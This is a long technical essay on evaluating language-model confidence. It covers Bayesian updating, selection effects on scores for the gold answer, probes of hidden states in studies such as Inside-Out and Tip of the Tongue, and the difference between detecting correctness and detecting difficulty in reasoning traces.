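$$\sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j} - 1 = \sum_j \frac{(\rho_j-\lambda_j)^2}{\lambda_j} \ge 0.$$

The expected probability of the truth therefore never falls. It stays level only when ρⱼ equals λⱼ for every signal, which means the signal carries no information about whether this state is the true one. Francetich and Kreps give a longer proof, which also shows that the expected logarithm of the probability never falls. The statistician I. J. Good credited that version to Turing. The same argument applies to each later signal, however the signals depend on one another, as long as the reasoner's probabilities for them are accurate.

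This holds on average, but a single signal can still mislead. In Francetich and Kreps's example, Alice thinks there is a 10% chance that a die is loaded so that it shows five with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6. Suppose it is loaded. Her probability for "loaded" will rise to 0.118 if the next throw is a five, which happens one time in five, and fall to 0.096 otherwise. The average is 0.1006, slightly above where she started. Yet tau over that one step would average −0.6, because the small falls are more common than the larger rises.

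So the theorem guarantees a rising average, but a tau of 1 requires a stronger condition, such as every clue ruling out at least one wrong city and never the right one. Clues in the guessing games come fairly close to this, so an ideal reasoner would have a tau near 1 for the true city. The models' taus are lower, ranging from 0.94 for P(Sufficient) with Qwen 72B on GUESS to −0.11 for directly stated confidence with Llama 70B on the same game.

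### Why the rise appears only to someone with the answer key

A steadily rising probability may seem to conflict with another property of Bayesian reasoning. *Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test of whether language models update their beliefs rationally. The test relies on the rule that a reasoner should not be able to predict the direction of its own next update. If the reasoner could foresee at turn 1 that Bogor's probability would rise, it should already have raised it.

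The two properties are compatible because they average over different things. At turn 1 the reasoner is about to learn whether the city is coastal or inland, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.50. "Coastal" would lower its probability for Bogor to 0 and "inland" would raise it to 0.20, so the average is 0.10, which is Bogor's present probability. The experimenter knows that the city is Bogor and that the answer will be "inland", and so is certain of the rise to 0.20.

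The upward trend thus comes partly from using the answer key to choose which city to follow. Someone who followed Tokyo through the same dialogue would see its probability drop to zero. Researchers can legitimately use the key this way, but a rising score for the gold answer doesn't indicate any knowledge beyond what the clues supply.

An ideal reasoner's confidence in its own best guess also rises on average across all the cities the secret might have been. If the answer is "coastal", the reasoner becomes certain of Tokyo, and if it is "inland", its confidence in its best guess is 0.44. The average is 0.72, up from 0.50. Confidence falls in games where the secret is an unexpected city, such as Bogor. A dataset full of such games would therefore lower the current-answer tau even for an ideal reasoner.

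### How far models are from the ideal

In the city game, the ideal probabilities can't be known because they depend on how likely each city was to begin with. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built tasks for which the ideal probabilities are known. In one, a model reads profiles of four types of film viewer, then sees a new viewer's ratings of 50 films one at a time. After each rating, it chooses the viewer's type from four lettered options, and the probabilities of the letters are its confidence in the four types. The researchers rotated the types through the letters and combined the results so that any preference for a particular letter would cancel out. They also replaced film titles and genres with meaningless labels, so the models had to rely on the ratings.

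The experiment covered seven Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, the probability of the true type rose as ratings accumulated. This is better evidence than a rising P(True) would be, because the four probabilities add up to 1, so the true type can gain only what the wrong types lose. But the models stayed below the ideal curve. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with the ideal probabilities and 100 is no overlap, the average distance was 61.4 for the smallest Llama model and 45.4 for the largest. Some distance was inevitable, since the ideal calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings and the models were given only averages.

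The models also had to predict the same viewer's rating of another film, and larger models often did worse at this. The distance from the ideal was 28.1 for the smallest Llama model and 53.0 for the largest, even though the largest was better at identifying the viewer's type. In a medical task, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 0.80 to the patient's true communication style (for example, exaggerating or playing down symptoms) by the middle of the conversation, but their errors in judging the case's urgency stayed roughly the same. As models grew more confident in one true answer, they did not reliably improve on a second answer that should have depended on it.

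Tau also ignores how large each change is. A move from 0.10 to 0.11 counts as much as a move from 0.10 to 0.90. When Samanta and colleagues showed models a series of coin flips, the larger models moved in the right direction but often too far, predicting heads or tails with more confidence than the flips justified. Igoe and colleagues found the same fault with biological evidence. They compared the size of each change in a model's stated probability with the change in the odds that the outcomes warranted. Every model overreacted. Without reasoning, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B made updates about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less. All these models became more confident in the true label as evidence accumulated, so they would pass a test that measured only direction.

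### For self-consistency, the result is a fact about accuracy

Suppose three of twenty samples at some turn name Bogor, the true answer. The self-consistency score for Bogor is then 3/20, or 0.15, and so is the accuracy of those samples. Because the two are the same quantity, a rising self-consistency score for the true answer means only that the model answers correctly more often as it gets more clues.

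Self-consistency is also the method whose tau rises most when confidence is measured on the gold answer instead of the current one. The gain is largest on GUESS, where the average over the four models rises from 0.15 to 0.60. As clues arrived, samples named the right city more often, but their agreement on the model's current answer showed little trend. The increase in correct samples confirms that the clues are useful, as the researchers designed them to be, but it involves no judgment by the model about an answer.

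Sequence likelihood would have the same limitation, since the likelihood of the gold answer is the probability that the model would write it. This probability is useful in training, where answer keys are available. *A²TGPO* (2026) trains models that use tools over several turns. Like an earlier method called IGPO, it rewards each turn before the last by how much that turn raises the probability of the gold answer. A web search that makes "Bogor" more likely is rewarded even if the model would still have answered "Delhi". The reward measures how useful the search was, and it works whether or not the model can tell that Bogor is right.

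P(True), P(Sufficient) and verbalized confidence, by contrast, have the model assess an answer it may never have produced, so their definitions do not make the score for the gold answer equal to accuracy. The evidence for the researchers' cautious conclusion therefore has to come from these methods.

### The gold answer has more room to rise

A model has just chosen its current answer over the alternatives, so its confidence in that answer tends to start high. In the experiment with empty clues, the average P(True) for the model's own answer on 20Q before the new clue was 95.5% for Llama 70B and 91.5% for Llama 8B. Scores that high have little room to rise, and small random changes will lower them about as often as raise them. Confidence in the gold answer doesn't have the same reason to start high. At an early turn the model may not have considered that answer at all, which leaves its score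 almost the whole scale to rise.

Scores that bunch together also produce ties, which pull tau toward zero. An eight-turn dialogue has 28 pairs of turns. If a model's stated confidence is 90% for the first four turns and 95% for the last four, it rises in only the 16 pairs that span the change, so tau is 16/28, or 0.57. This is the highest tau that a score with two values can reach over eight turns.

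Scores based on token probabilities also bunch together. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) measured P(True) for Qwen3-8B's answers to trivia questions. So many right and wrong answers scored at the very top of the scale that any cut-off accepting a reasonable share of the right ones also accepted at least 24% of the wrong ones.

The same arithmetic gives reason to doubt that P(Sufficient) measures sufficiency. A perfect judge of sufficiency would score the gold answer 0 while any other city still fitted and 1 once none did, so its tau over eight turns could not exceed 0.57. If the last alternative was ruled out only on the final turn, only seven of the 28 pairs would rise and tau would be 0.25. The models' taus on the guessing games were between 0.65 and 0.94.

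A model that is unsure whether the clues suffice could reasonably give an intermediate probability, so a gradual rise isn't necessarily an error. But the gradual rise suggests that P(Sufficient) works in practice as a graded rating of how well the answer fits the clues. The very high tau therefore supports reading the score as a measure of accumulating evidence rather than as a literal judgment of sufficiency.

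### Only dialogues with a happy ending

20Q and GUESS contain only solved dialogues, so they leave out games in which the guesser got stuck or moved away from the truth. In those games, confidence in the true answer would be most likely to stall or fall.

Selecting by outcome can create a trend where there is none. Imagine a score that moves up or down by one step at random, three times. There are eight equally likely paths, and their average tau is 0. Now keep only the four paths that end above where they started:

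| Path | Successive scores | Tau |
|---|---|---|
| Up, up, up | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| Up, up, down | 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0.50 |
| Up, down, up | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.33 |
| Down, up, up | 0, −1, 0, 1 | 0.50 |

The average is now 0.58, even though every step was random. The filter in the guessing games is less direct, because it depended on the guesser's answers when the dialogue was created, not on the scores of the models that later replayed it. But it selects sets of clues that led one model to the true answer, and those clues will probably also help other models with similar knowledge.

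The filter can't be the whole explanation, because the quiz sets GRACE and TRICKME did not go through it. On these sets, tau for the gold answer was between 0.49 and 0.86, and it was higher than tau for the current answer in 37 of 40 comparisons. But quiz writers order their clues from hard to easy, so these questions also lead toward the answer by design.

The size of the gain does fit the explanations given so far. The current and gold answers are the same whenever the model is right, so the two scores can differ only on turns when it is wrong. The gain averages 0.21 in the guessing games, where models were wrong on most turns, and 0.12 on the quiz sets, where they were wrong on fewer turns.

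### A score that only counts turns

Suppose ten dialogues have four turns each, and the model answers correctly in one dialogue at turn 1, two at turn 2, four at turn 3 and eight at turn 4. A program ignores the clues and the answers and uses only the turn number, outputting 0.1 at turn 1, 0.2 at turn 2, 0.4 at turn 3 and 0.8 at turn 4.

| Turn | Score given to every answer | Right answers | AUROC within the turn |
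|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 4 of 10 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 8 of 10 | 0.5 |

With one bin per turn, this program has an InfoECE of 0 and a tau of 1. Yet at any given turn the program assigns the same number to right and wrong answers, and an AUROC of 0.5 within the turn shows that it can't separate them. (If the dialogues had different lengths, the program would also need to know in advance where each one would end.)

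Computing one AUROC over all 40 answers would hide the problem. The 15 right answers and 25 wrong ones make 375 pairs. The right answer scores higher in 270 pairs and ties in 65, so the AUROC is (270 + 32.5)/375, or 0.81. The program appears to distinguish right answers from wrong ones because right answers mostly come late and it gives later answers higher scores.

Scoring the gold answer doesn't reveal that the program only counts turns either. The program gives Bogor 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for a tau of 1, and would give the same scores to Chiang Mai or Reykjavik. The empty-clue experiment indicates that the models' scores depend on more than the number of turns, since P(Sufficient) usually fell after an uninformative reply. But that experiment tested scores for the current answer, and P(True) sometimes rose when only an extra turn was added.

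Mixing easy and hard questions causes the same confusion. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. A score of 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which the AUROC is 0.9 for two questions together and 0.5 for each one separately.

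Both teams found milder versions of this in real models. Taubenfeld and colleagues tested nine models on four sets of reasoning problems. After they rescaled the scores, asking a model to rate its answer as 0 or 1 gave the best calibration of four methods, with an ECE of 0.005. But when they compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the right one had the higher score only 52.2% of the time. P(True) had a worse ECE, 0.030, but gave the right answer the higher score 62.3% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tested four scores based on token probabilities on five models, using competition mathematics and difficult science questions. In all 20 combinations, the score was better at identifying which questions the model tended to get right than which of its answers to one question was right.

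Neither study involved dialogues, but the lesson applies to them too. A late turn is like an easy question, because the model is more likely to be right whatever it answers. A score may reflect that general improvement without containing any information about the particular answer.

### What remains of the inference

Some of the result holds despite all these objections. P(True) and P(Sufficient) had a higher tau for the gold answer in all 32 comparisons, including the 16 on quiz sets, which still included the unsolved questions. These methods supply an answer and ask the model to judge it, so the result doesn't just restate accuracy. The most natural explanation is that the models check the proposed answer against the clues, at least roughly, and rate it higher as more clues fit.

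This supports the cautious claim if "recognize" means seeing that an answer fits once someone has supplied it. Confirming that Bogor is an inland, tropical city in Southeast Asia is much easier than thinking of Bogor. On GUESS, Qwen 72B's P(Sufficient) for the true city rose almost continuously, yet the model named that city on only 16% of turns. A high score for the true city is of little use when the system must first choose which city to score.

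The gap between the two taus is much weaker evidence than the rise itself. An ideal reasoner would show a gap, and a low ceiling on the score or a set of unexpected answers would also produce one. The gap therefore can't show that a model has information about the truth that is missing from its confidence in its own answer. To show that, researchers would need three controls that the city-game study doesn't report for the gold answer.

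**Wrong candidates at the same turns.** At each turn, the experimenter would score Bogor alongside wrong answers such as Chiang Mai, Delhi and Bengaluru. If all of them rise together, the rise for Bogor is weak evidence of anything specific to Bogor. Some shared rise is likely, because models often accept incompatible answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked Qwen3-8B about ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, one at a time. If at most one candidate can be right, the probabilities shouldn't add up to more than 1, but they often did, even after the researchers corrected for candidates that meant the same thing. The average total was higher on questions the model had answered wrongly.

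Their explanation is that a model with little relevant knowledge treats a claim's appearance in the prompt as evidence for it. This effect alone wouldn't make Bogor's score rise. If it is strongest when the model has the least relevant knowledge, it should inflate Bogor's score most in the early turns and so flatten the rise. But it does make the level of the score hard to interpret. One remedy is to divide the score by the total over all the candidates. If P(True) rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for both Bogor and Chiang Mai, tau is 1 for each, but Bogor's share of the total stays at one half, which would be correct if the clues fit both cities.

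Zhang and colleagues tested empty clues only with the model's current answer, which can change between measurements. Measuring confidence in the true answer, Bogor, before and after the clue would keep the answer fixed. That confidence should rise after a real clue that favours Bogor and stay level after an empty one. The experimenter could also measure confidence in a wrong city that the next clue rules out. For example, confidence in Delhi should drop when the model learns that the target city has a tropical climate.

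Igoe and colleagues ran a similar test with biological hypotheses. On average, every model became more confident in a hypothesis after experimental results that supported it and less confident after results that counted against it. Inconclusive results changed its confidence little. Half of the hypotheses were false, so a model that grew surer of every hypothesis would have gained confidence in the correct label on the true ones and lost as much on the false ones. The test is therefore better evidence than the city game that confidence in the truth can rise because of what the results contain. It also included frontier models from 2026. However, the task had only two possible labels, and the researchers always supplied the hypothesis.

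**AUROC within a turn** would show whether right current answers score higher than wrong ones when the number of clues is the same. Comparing answers at turn 4 across all the dialogues would remove the advantage of a turn counter. Differences between secrets would still affect the result, because a model may be both more accurate and more confident when the city is Tokyo than when it is Bogor. For a stricter test, researchers could sample many answers to one prompt at one turn and compare the scores of the right and wrong ones. On GUESS, where the tested models were right on only 13% to 19% of turns, many prompts would yield no right answer in twenty attempts. Researchers would have to draw more samples or concentrate on later turns, where right and wrong answers are both common.

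## Can a model rank the true answer above plausible wrong ones?

The city-game study lacked a control that scored the gold answer against wrong answers to the same question. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for single questions rather than dialogues, using three open models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B). It tested whether a model's hidden states rank the answers better than its output probabilities do, and it calls any such advantage hidden knowledge.

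### The share of pairs in the right order

Their measure, K, needs a set A of correct answers to a question q and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A can have several members, because "NYC" and "New York City" are both right. A scoring function S gives every answer a number, and K is the share of correct-wrong pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher one:

$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\bigr]$$

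The term in the sum is 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. K is close to an AUROC computed for one question at a time, except that ties count as losses. Because K is computed per question, easy questions can't inflate it.

One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
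|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking by the probability of writing each answer gets three pairs right, because Volvo ranks above every wrong answer except BMW and Volvo Buses ranks above none. P(True) gets five pairs right and gives Volvo Buses and BMW Group the same score. The probe gets all eight right, but its highest score is below 0.5, so a system that accepted only answers scoring above 0.5 would reject all six.

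### What the hidden states add

The questions asked who made a product, who wrote a book, who a person married or which label represented a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each of about 1,700 questions, they took the model's greedy answer (produced by choosing the most probable token at every step) and sampled 1,000 more. A different model compared each answer with the gold answer. The gold answer was missing from the samples for 64% of questions, so the researchers added it to those. The wrong answers came from the model's own samples, which makes the test much harder than one with random company names.

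The researchers compared a linear probe with three scores based on output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and P(True). They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one sampled from the same model, so the probe had to learn to separate answers to the same question.

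The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best other score, with gaps of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a K of 0.70 against 0.50 would be a 40% gap. P(True) was always the best of the three output scores, and Llama's gap is small because P(True) did especially well with that model.

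The researchers define knowledge as hidden only if the internal score beats every possible score based on output probabilities, but they tested only three such scores. A better prompt for P(True), perhaps with the worked examples that helped Kadavath and colleagues, might narrow the gap between the internal score and the output-based ones, and a better probe might widen it.

### Answers that 1,000 samples never produce

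For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. On 9% of all questions, the model never produced the gold answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong answer when it was added. The share falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the gold answer a probability below 0.01.

Sampling more would recover few of these answers, because a model produces an answer only as often as its probability dictates. If that probability is p, the chance of seeing the answer at least once in n samples is

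$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

In 1,000 samples, an answer with a probability of one in a thousand has a 63% chance of appearing at least once, but an answer with a probability of one in a million has only a 0.1% chance. The rarer answer would need about 693,000 samples for an even chance of appearing. The probe can't find such a rare answer either, because it only ranks answers that someone has already proposed.

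Changing the conditions under which the model answers works better. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B about the same four relations and let them reason before answering. With reasoning, up to 100 samples included correct answers that did not appear in the same number of samples without it. Even meaningless reasoning text, "Let me think." repeated many times, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on these questions from 45.7% to 55.4%.

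Training can also lead models to give such answers. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, rewarded models for correct answers to factual questions and then tested them on different facts. When the right answer had not appeared in 128 samples before training, the trained models gave it as their greedy answer in 6% to 13% of cases. However, the untrained models could usually produce the answers gained through training if they had 256 attempts, so many of these answers had been rare rather than unavailable.

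Outsiders can't probe frontier models, so the closest evidence comes from their behavior. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Inside-Out*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it, two of them reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning the frontier models failed to recall 26% to 34%. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when a model had to produce the answer, but generally no harder when it had to pick the answer from four options.

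In that last result, the model ranks the true answer above plausible wrong ones without a probe. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model recalls only in the right context. This seems a better description than "hidden", since an ordinary prompt often gets the fact out.

### Did the probe read the answer or learn the task?

A probe's success might reflect what it learned from its labels rather than what the hidden states contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this by training probes on an older language model, ELMo, to label each word's part of speech. They then trained the same kinds of probe on labels assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with a hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high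 accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about what ELMo's hidden states contain. Accuracy on random labels doesn't depend only on the probe, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it also dropped when the hidden states came from a randomly initialised model.

The probe in *Inside-Out* can't have learned the test facts from its labels. It is linear, and the researchers removed test questions from its training set, along with people who were the subject of a marriage question in one set and the answer to one in the other. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 2,000 questions made almost no difference, but a probe that was memorising facts should have kept improving.

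The probe could still have learned rules of thumb. In the Volvo example, choosing the answer that shares a word with the question would rank all eight pairs correctly, with no knowledge of buses required. The same rule would help with spouses who share a surname. It would seldom help with authors or record labels, but the probe did best on those too.

A probe might also learn to prefer neat, dataset-style names. The correct answers in its training data were greedy answers that matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled with far more randomness than usual. The gold answers that the researchers added have the same neat style, so this preference could raise their rank. One could test this by adding a wrong name from the same dataset, such as another manufacturer that the model never sampled, and counting how often the probe ranks it first.

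Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, ran a similar control on a different task. They gave models a list of premises and a conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. On Qwen3-0.6B, a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.962. It still reached 0.817 without the premises, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But when the invalid conclusion used the same words in swapped roles, the AUROC fell from 0.915 with the premises to 0.592 without them, so the probe must have used the model's processing of the premises in that case.

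Their other task provides the most direct evidence against the objection. A model reads a series of moves on a grid and judges a claim about where they end. Qwen3-0.6B can't follow paths of four to six moves, and on these paths a probe trained on about 1,600 examples reached only 0.58. If labels were enough to teach a linear probe the task, the probe should have succeeded here too.

Longer answers have many more surface features than one- or two-word names, and a selector can use these to pick a right answer without judging whether it is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe that chose among four sampled answers to each question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong samples, the probe picked a right one 34 times, where random choice would average 23. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had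 a final-answer line picked a right one 35 times.

Another control is to train the probe on a different model's hidden states. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly from states computed on the question alone, which also carry information about the question's difficulty. Another model's states worked about as well overall as the model's own. But on questions that one model got right and the other wrong, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Learning the task from the labels alone would not explain the advantage for facts.

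### A misplaced threshold

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most "hidden" knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 of their logic questions, although the correct answer to half of them was NO. A logit is a token's raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. The gap between the model's YES and NO logits still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887, compared with 0.964 for the probe. Moving the cut-off between YES and NO raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.980 for the logit gap and 0.989 for the probe, so the probe added almost nothing.

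However, a misplaced cut-off can't explain the 40% gap in *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same when they all shift by the same amount. Gekhman and colleagues computed P(True) from the logits of the two answer options, so it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those logits. *Inside-Out* therefore already includes the comparison that Villuri and colleagues call for, and the probe ranked answers better than P(True) did.

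The two studies' results may differ because of how well the models could do the task. Villuri and colleagues found their largest gap, 0.70 against 0.59, on short grid paths that the small model could only partly follow. The models in *Inside-Out* were similarly weak, with a greedy accuracy of about 21%.

### From the middle layers to the first token

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, looked at where the correct answer gets lost inside the model. They asked whether one can decode the first token of the gold answer from the middle layers, which they call "read", and whether the model's output ranks that token first, which they call "write". If a is the gold token, b its strongest competitor and z their logits at the output, the selection margin is

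$$M = z_a - z_b.$$

Suppose the correct answer is Bogor. Its first token, "Bog", has a logit of 11.2, and "Jak", the first token of Jakarta, has a logit of 12.0. The margin is 11.2 − 12.0 = −0.8, so the model starts writing Jakarta. The margin can be negative even if "Bog" was easy to decode halfway through the network.

The main experiment used 500 factual questions and eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A failure was a question on which the gold token did not rank first at the output. The researchers counted a failure as readable if the gold token scored higher in the middle layers than up to eight decoys, which were the first tokens of other answers to the same type of question. They used three readers and a control:

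| Reader | How it decodes the middle layers | Readable failures, range over models |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the model's own output step early | 23.2–41.8% |
| Tuned reader | Converts each layer to the form of the last one before decoding | 33.3–42.5% |
| Trained probe | Learns to pick gold tokens over decoys | 27.2–30.8% |
| Control probe | Same training, but with a random candidate marked as correct | 10.0–14.9% |

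Picking one of nine candidates at random would succeed 11% of the time, and the control probe's success rate was about the same. The trained probe beat the control probe by 14 to 21 percentage points, so its success doesn't come from the candidates or the training procedure alone. The readers often disagreed about which failures were readable, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16% of failures. The test is also easier than the one in *Inside-Out* because the decoys came from the dataset. A readable gold token therefore ranked above other possible answers, but not necessarily above the wrong answer the model gave.

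The researchers then changed the model's final state to give the gold token as much support as first tokens typically have when the model answers correctly. This put the gold token first in 83% to 92% of failures, while a random change of the same size did so in at most 0.6%. When they let the model continue writing, only 30.5% to 38.0% of the full answers were correct.

The edit affects one token, and the model chooses the rest from states that nobody has corrected. After "Bog", it may well write "Bogotá". An answer of three tokens needs the right choice three times, and a model that was wrong about the first has no particular reason to be right about the others. (These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The original processed the final state incorrectly, and the researchers withdrew its division of models into two types.)

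### Present, used and available

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden states. Showing that the model uses it requires changing the information and seeing whether the output changes. In readable failures, Ruscio and Thompson removed the component that pointed toward the gold token from a middle layer. The selection margin fell by 1.4 to 3.5 logits, while removing a random component of the same size changed it by less than 0.1. So the model was using the information, but not strongly enough to select the right token.

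Among failures with similar margins, the edit to the final state worked less often on readable failures than on unreadable ones in all eight models, by 7 to 16 points, although the difference was statistically clear in only five. Wording mattered more than readability, and for some questions a model succeeded with one prompt format and failed with another. Copying the state that enters the later layers from the successful prompt into the failing one put the gold token first in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the state came from a different question.

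The edits require the gold token and the copying requires a prompt already known to work, so neither experiment is a method for correcting answers. *Inside-Out* shows more clearly what a user without an answer key can gain, because it used the scores to choose one answer from the 1,000 samples. The accuracies are averages over the three models.

| Way of choosing the answer | Accuracy | Needs the gold answer |
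|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 21.2% | No |
| Most common sample | 22.0% | No |
| Sample with the highest probability | 22.3% | No |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% | No |
| Highest probe score, with the gold answer added | 32.0% | Yes |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% | Yes |

The probe gains 2.5 points over the greedy answer, but it requires 1,000 samples per question and a labelled training set. It gains another 8.3 points only if someone adds the gold answer to the list, which a user can't do. A perfect judge would find a correct sample for 44.3% of questions, 20.6 points more than the probe does, so the larger loss is among answers the model did produce. The researchers point out that some of those correct samples may be lucky guesses, in which case the hidden states may contain nothing that would help a better probe find them.

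## Do hidden states show that this answer is right, or only that the question is easy?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working, called a trace, before it replies. It often reaches an answer and then tries another route, so its current answer can change several times within one trace. If the hidden states differ between correct and incorrect answers, a program could use them to stop the model as soon as it reaches a correct one.

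### A probe on every provisional answer

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the city game) tested this in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, using six open reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They split each trace into segments, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check", which tends to mark a fresh attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted each segment's answer and checked it against the correct one. They merged segments without an answer into the nearest segment with one. A probe then estimated the probability that each segment's answer was right from the last layer's hidden state at the segment's final token. The probe could be a small neural network, but a linear one often did about as well.

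The problems were school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH and the harder AIME) and logic puzzles (KnowLogic). Most AUROCs were above 0.7, and the AUROC for one 32-billion-parameter model exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test set has only 30 problems. Zhang and colleagues' tables include an AUROC of 0.67 on the logic puzzles and ECEs of up to 0.14 on AIME, although they write that every AUROC was above 0.7 and every ECE below 0.1.

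They also moved probes between datasets. The table gives AUROC and then ECE for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Trained on | Tested on GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

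The ranking of answers transferred fairly well between the mathematics sets, but calibration became much worse on AIME. One likely reason is that about 77% of this model's provisional answers were right on MATH and only 35% on AIME, so a probe trained on MATH greatly overestimates the chance that an AIME answer is right.

For early stopping, a program ended each trace at the first provisional answer whose probe score passed a threshold. On MATH, the same Llama model reached 88.6% accuracy without early stopping. With a threshold of 0.85 it used 24% fewer tokens and reached 88.2%, and with a threshold of 0.9 it used 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping every trace after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at the same number of tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but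 fail to use this information, and so keep reasoning after reaching a correct answer.

### How a probe can do well without judging the answer

A probe, like any other score, can get a high AUROC on a mix of easy and hard problems just by detecting which problems are hard. Suppose a model gives five provisional answers to each of two problems, one easy and one hard. One probe scores the answers only by the problem's difficulty. Another perfectly separates right from wrong answers within each problem, but its scores are generally higher on the hard problem.

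| | Easy problem | Hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional answers | 4 right, 1 wrong | 1 right, 4 wrong |
| Difficulty reader | 0.8 for all five | 0.2 for all five |
| Answer checker | 0.5 if right, 0.3 if wrong | 0.8 if right, 0.6 if wrong |

Five right answers and five wrong ones make 25 pairs. In eight of these, both answers are to the same problem, so the difficulty reader scores them equally. In the other 17, it ranks the right answer higher 16 times, because those 16 pairs match a right answer to the easy problem with a wrong answer to the hard one. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (16 + 4)/25, or 0.80. The answer checker ranks all eight same-problem pairs correctly but only one of the other 17, so its AUROC is 9/25, or 0.36, which is below chance. The difficulty reader therefore gets the higher AUROC, even though only the answer checker can tell right answers from wrong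 ones on the same problem.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes this as a formula. If λ is the share of right-wrong pairs that come from the same problem, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, λ is 8/25, or 0.32. The difficulty reader has a within-problem AUROC of 0.5 and a between-problem AUROC of 16/17, so the weighted average is again 0.80.

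In real test sets, λ is tiny. The Llama model gave 3,380 provisional answers to 491 MATH test problems, about seven each. If they were spread evenly, fewer than one right-wrong pair in a hundred would come from the same problem, so the reported AUROC almost entirely reflects comparisons between answers to different problems. Zhang and colleagues don't report a within-problem figure or a baseline that uses only the problem.

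The early-stopping result doesn't show that the probe detects whether an answer is correct, either. A probe that detected only difficulty would give every answer to a problem the same score, so it would stop the model at the first answer on easy problems and never stop it on hard ones. That could save many tokens, and it could well beat a rule that stops every trace after the same number of answers. The savings are real and useful whether the probe detects correctness or only difficulty.

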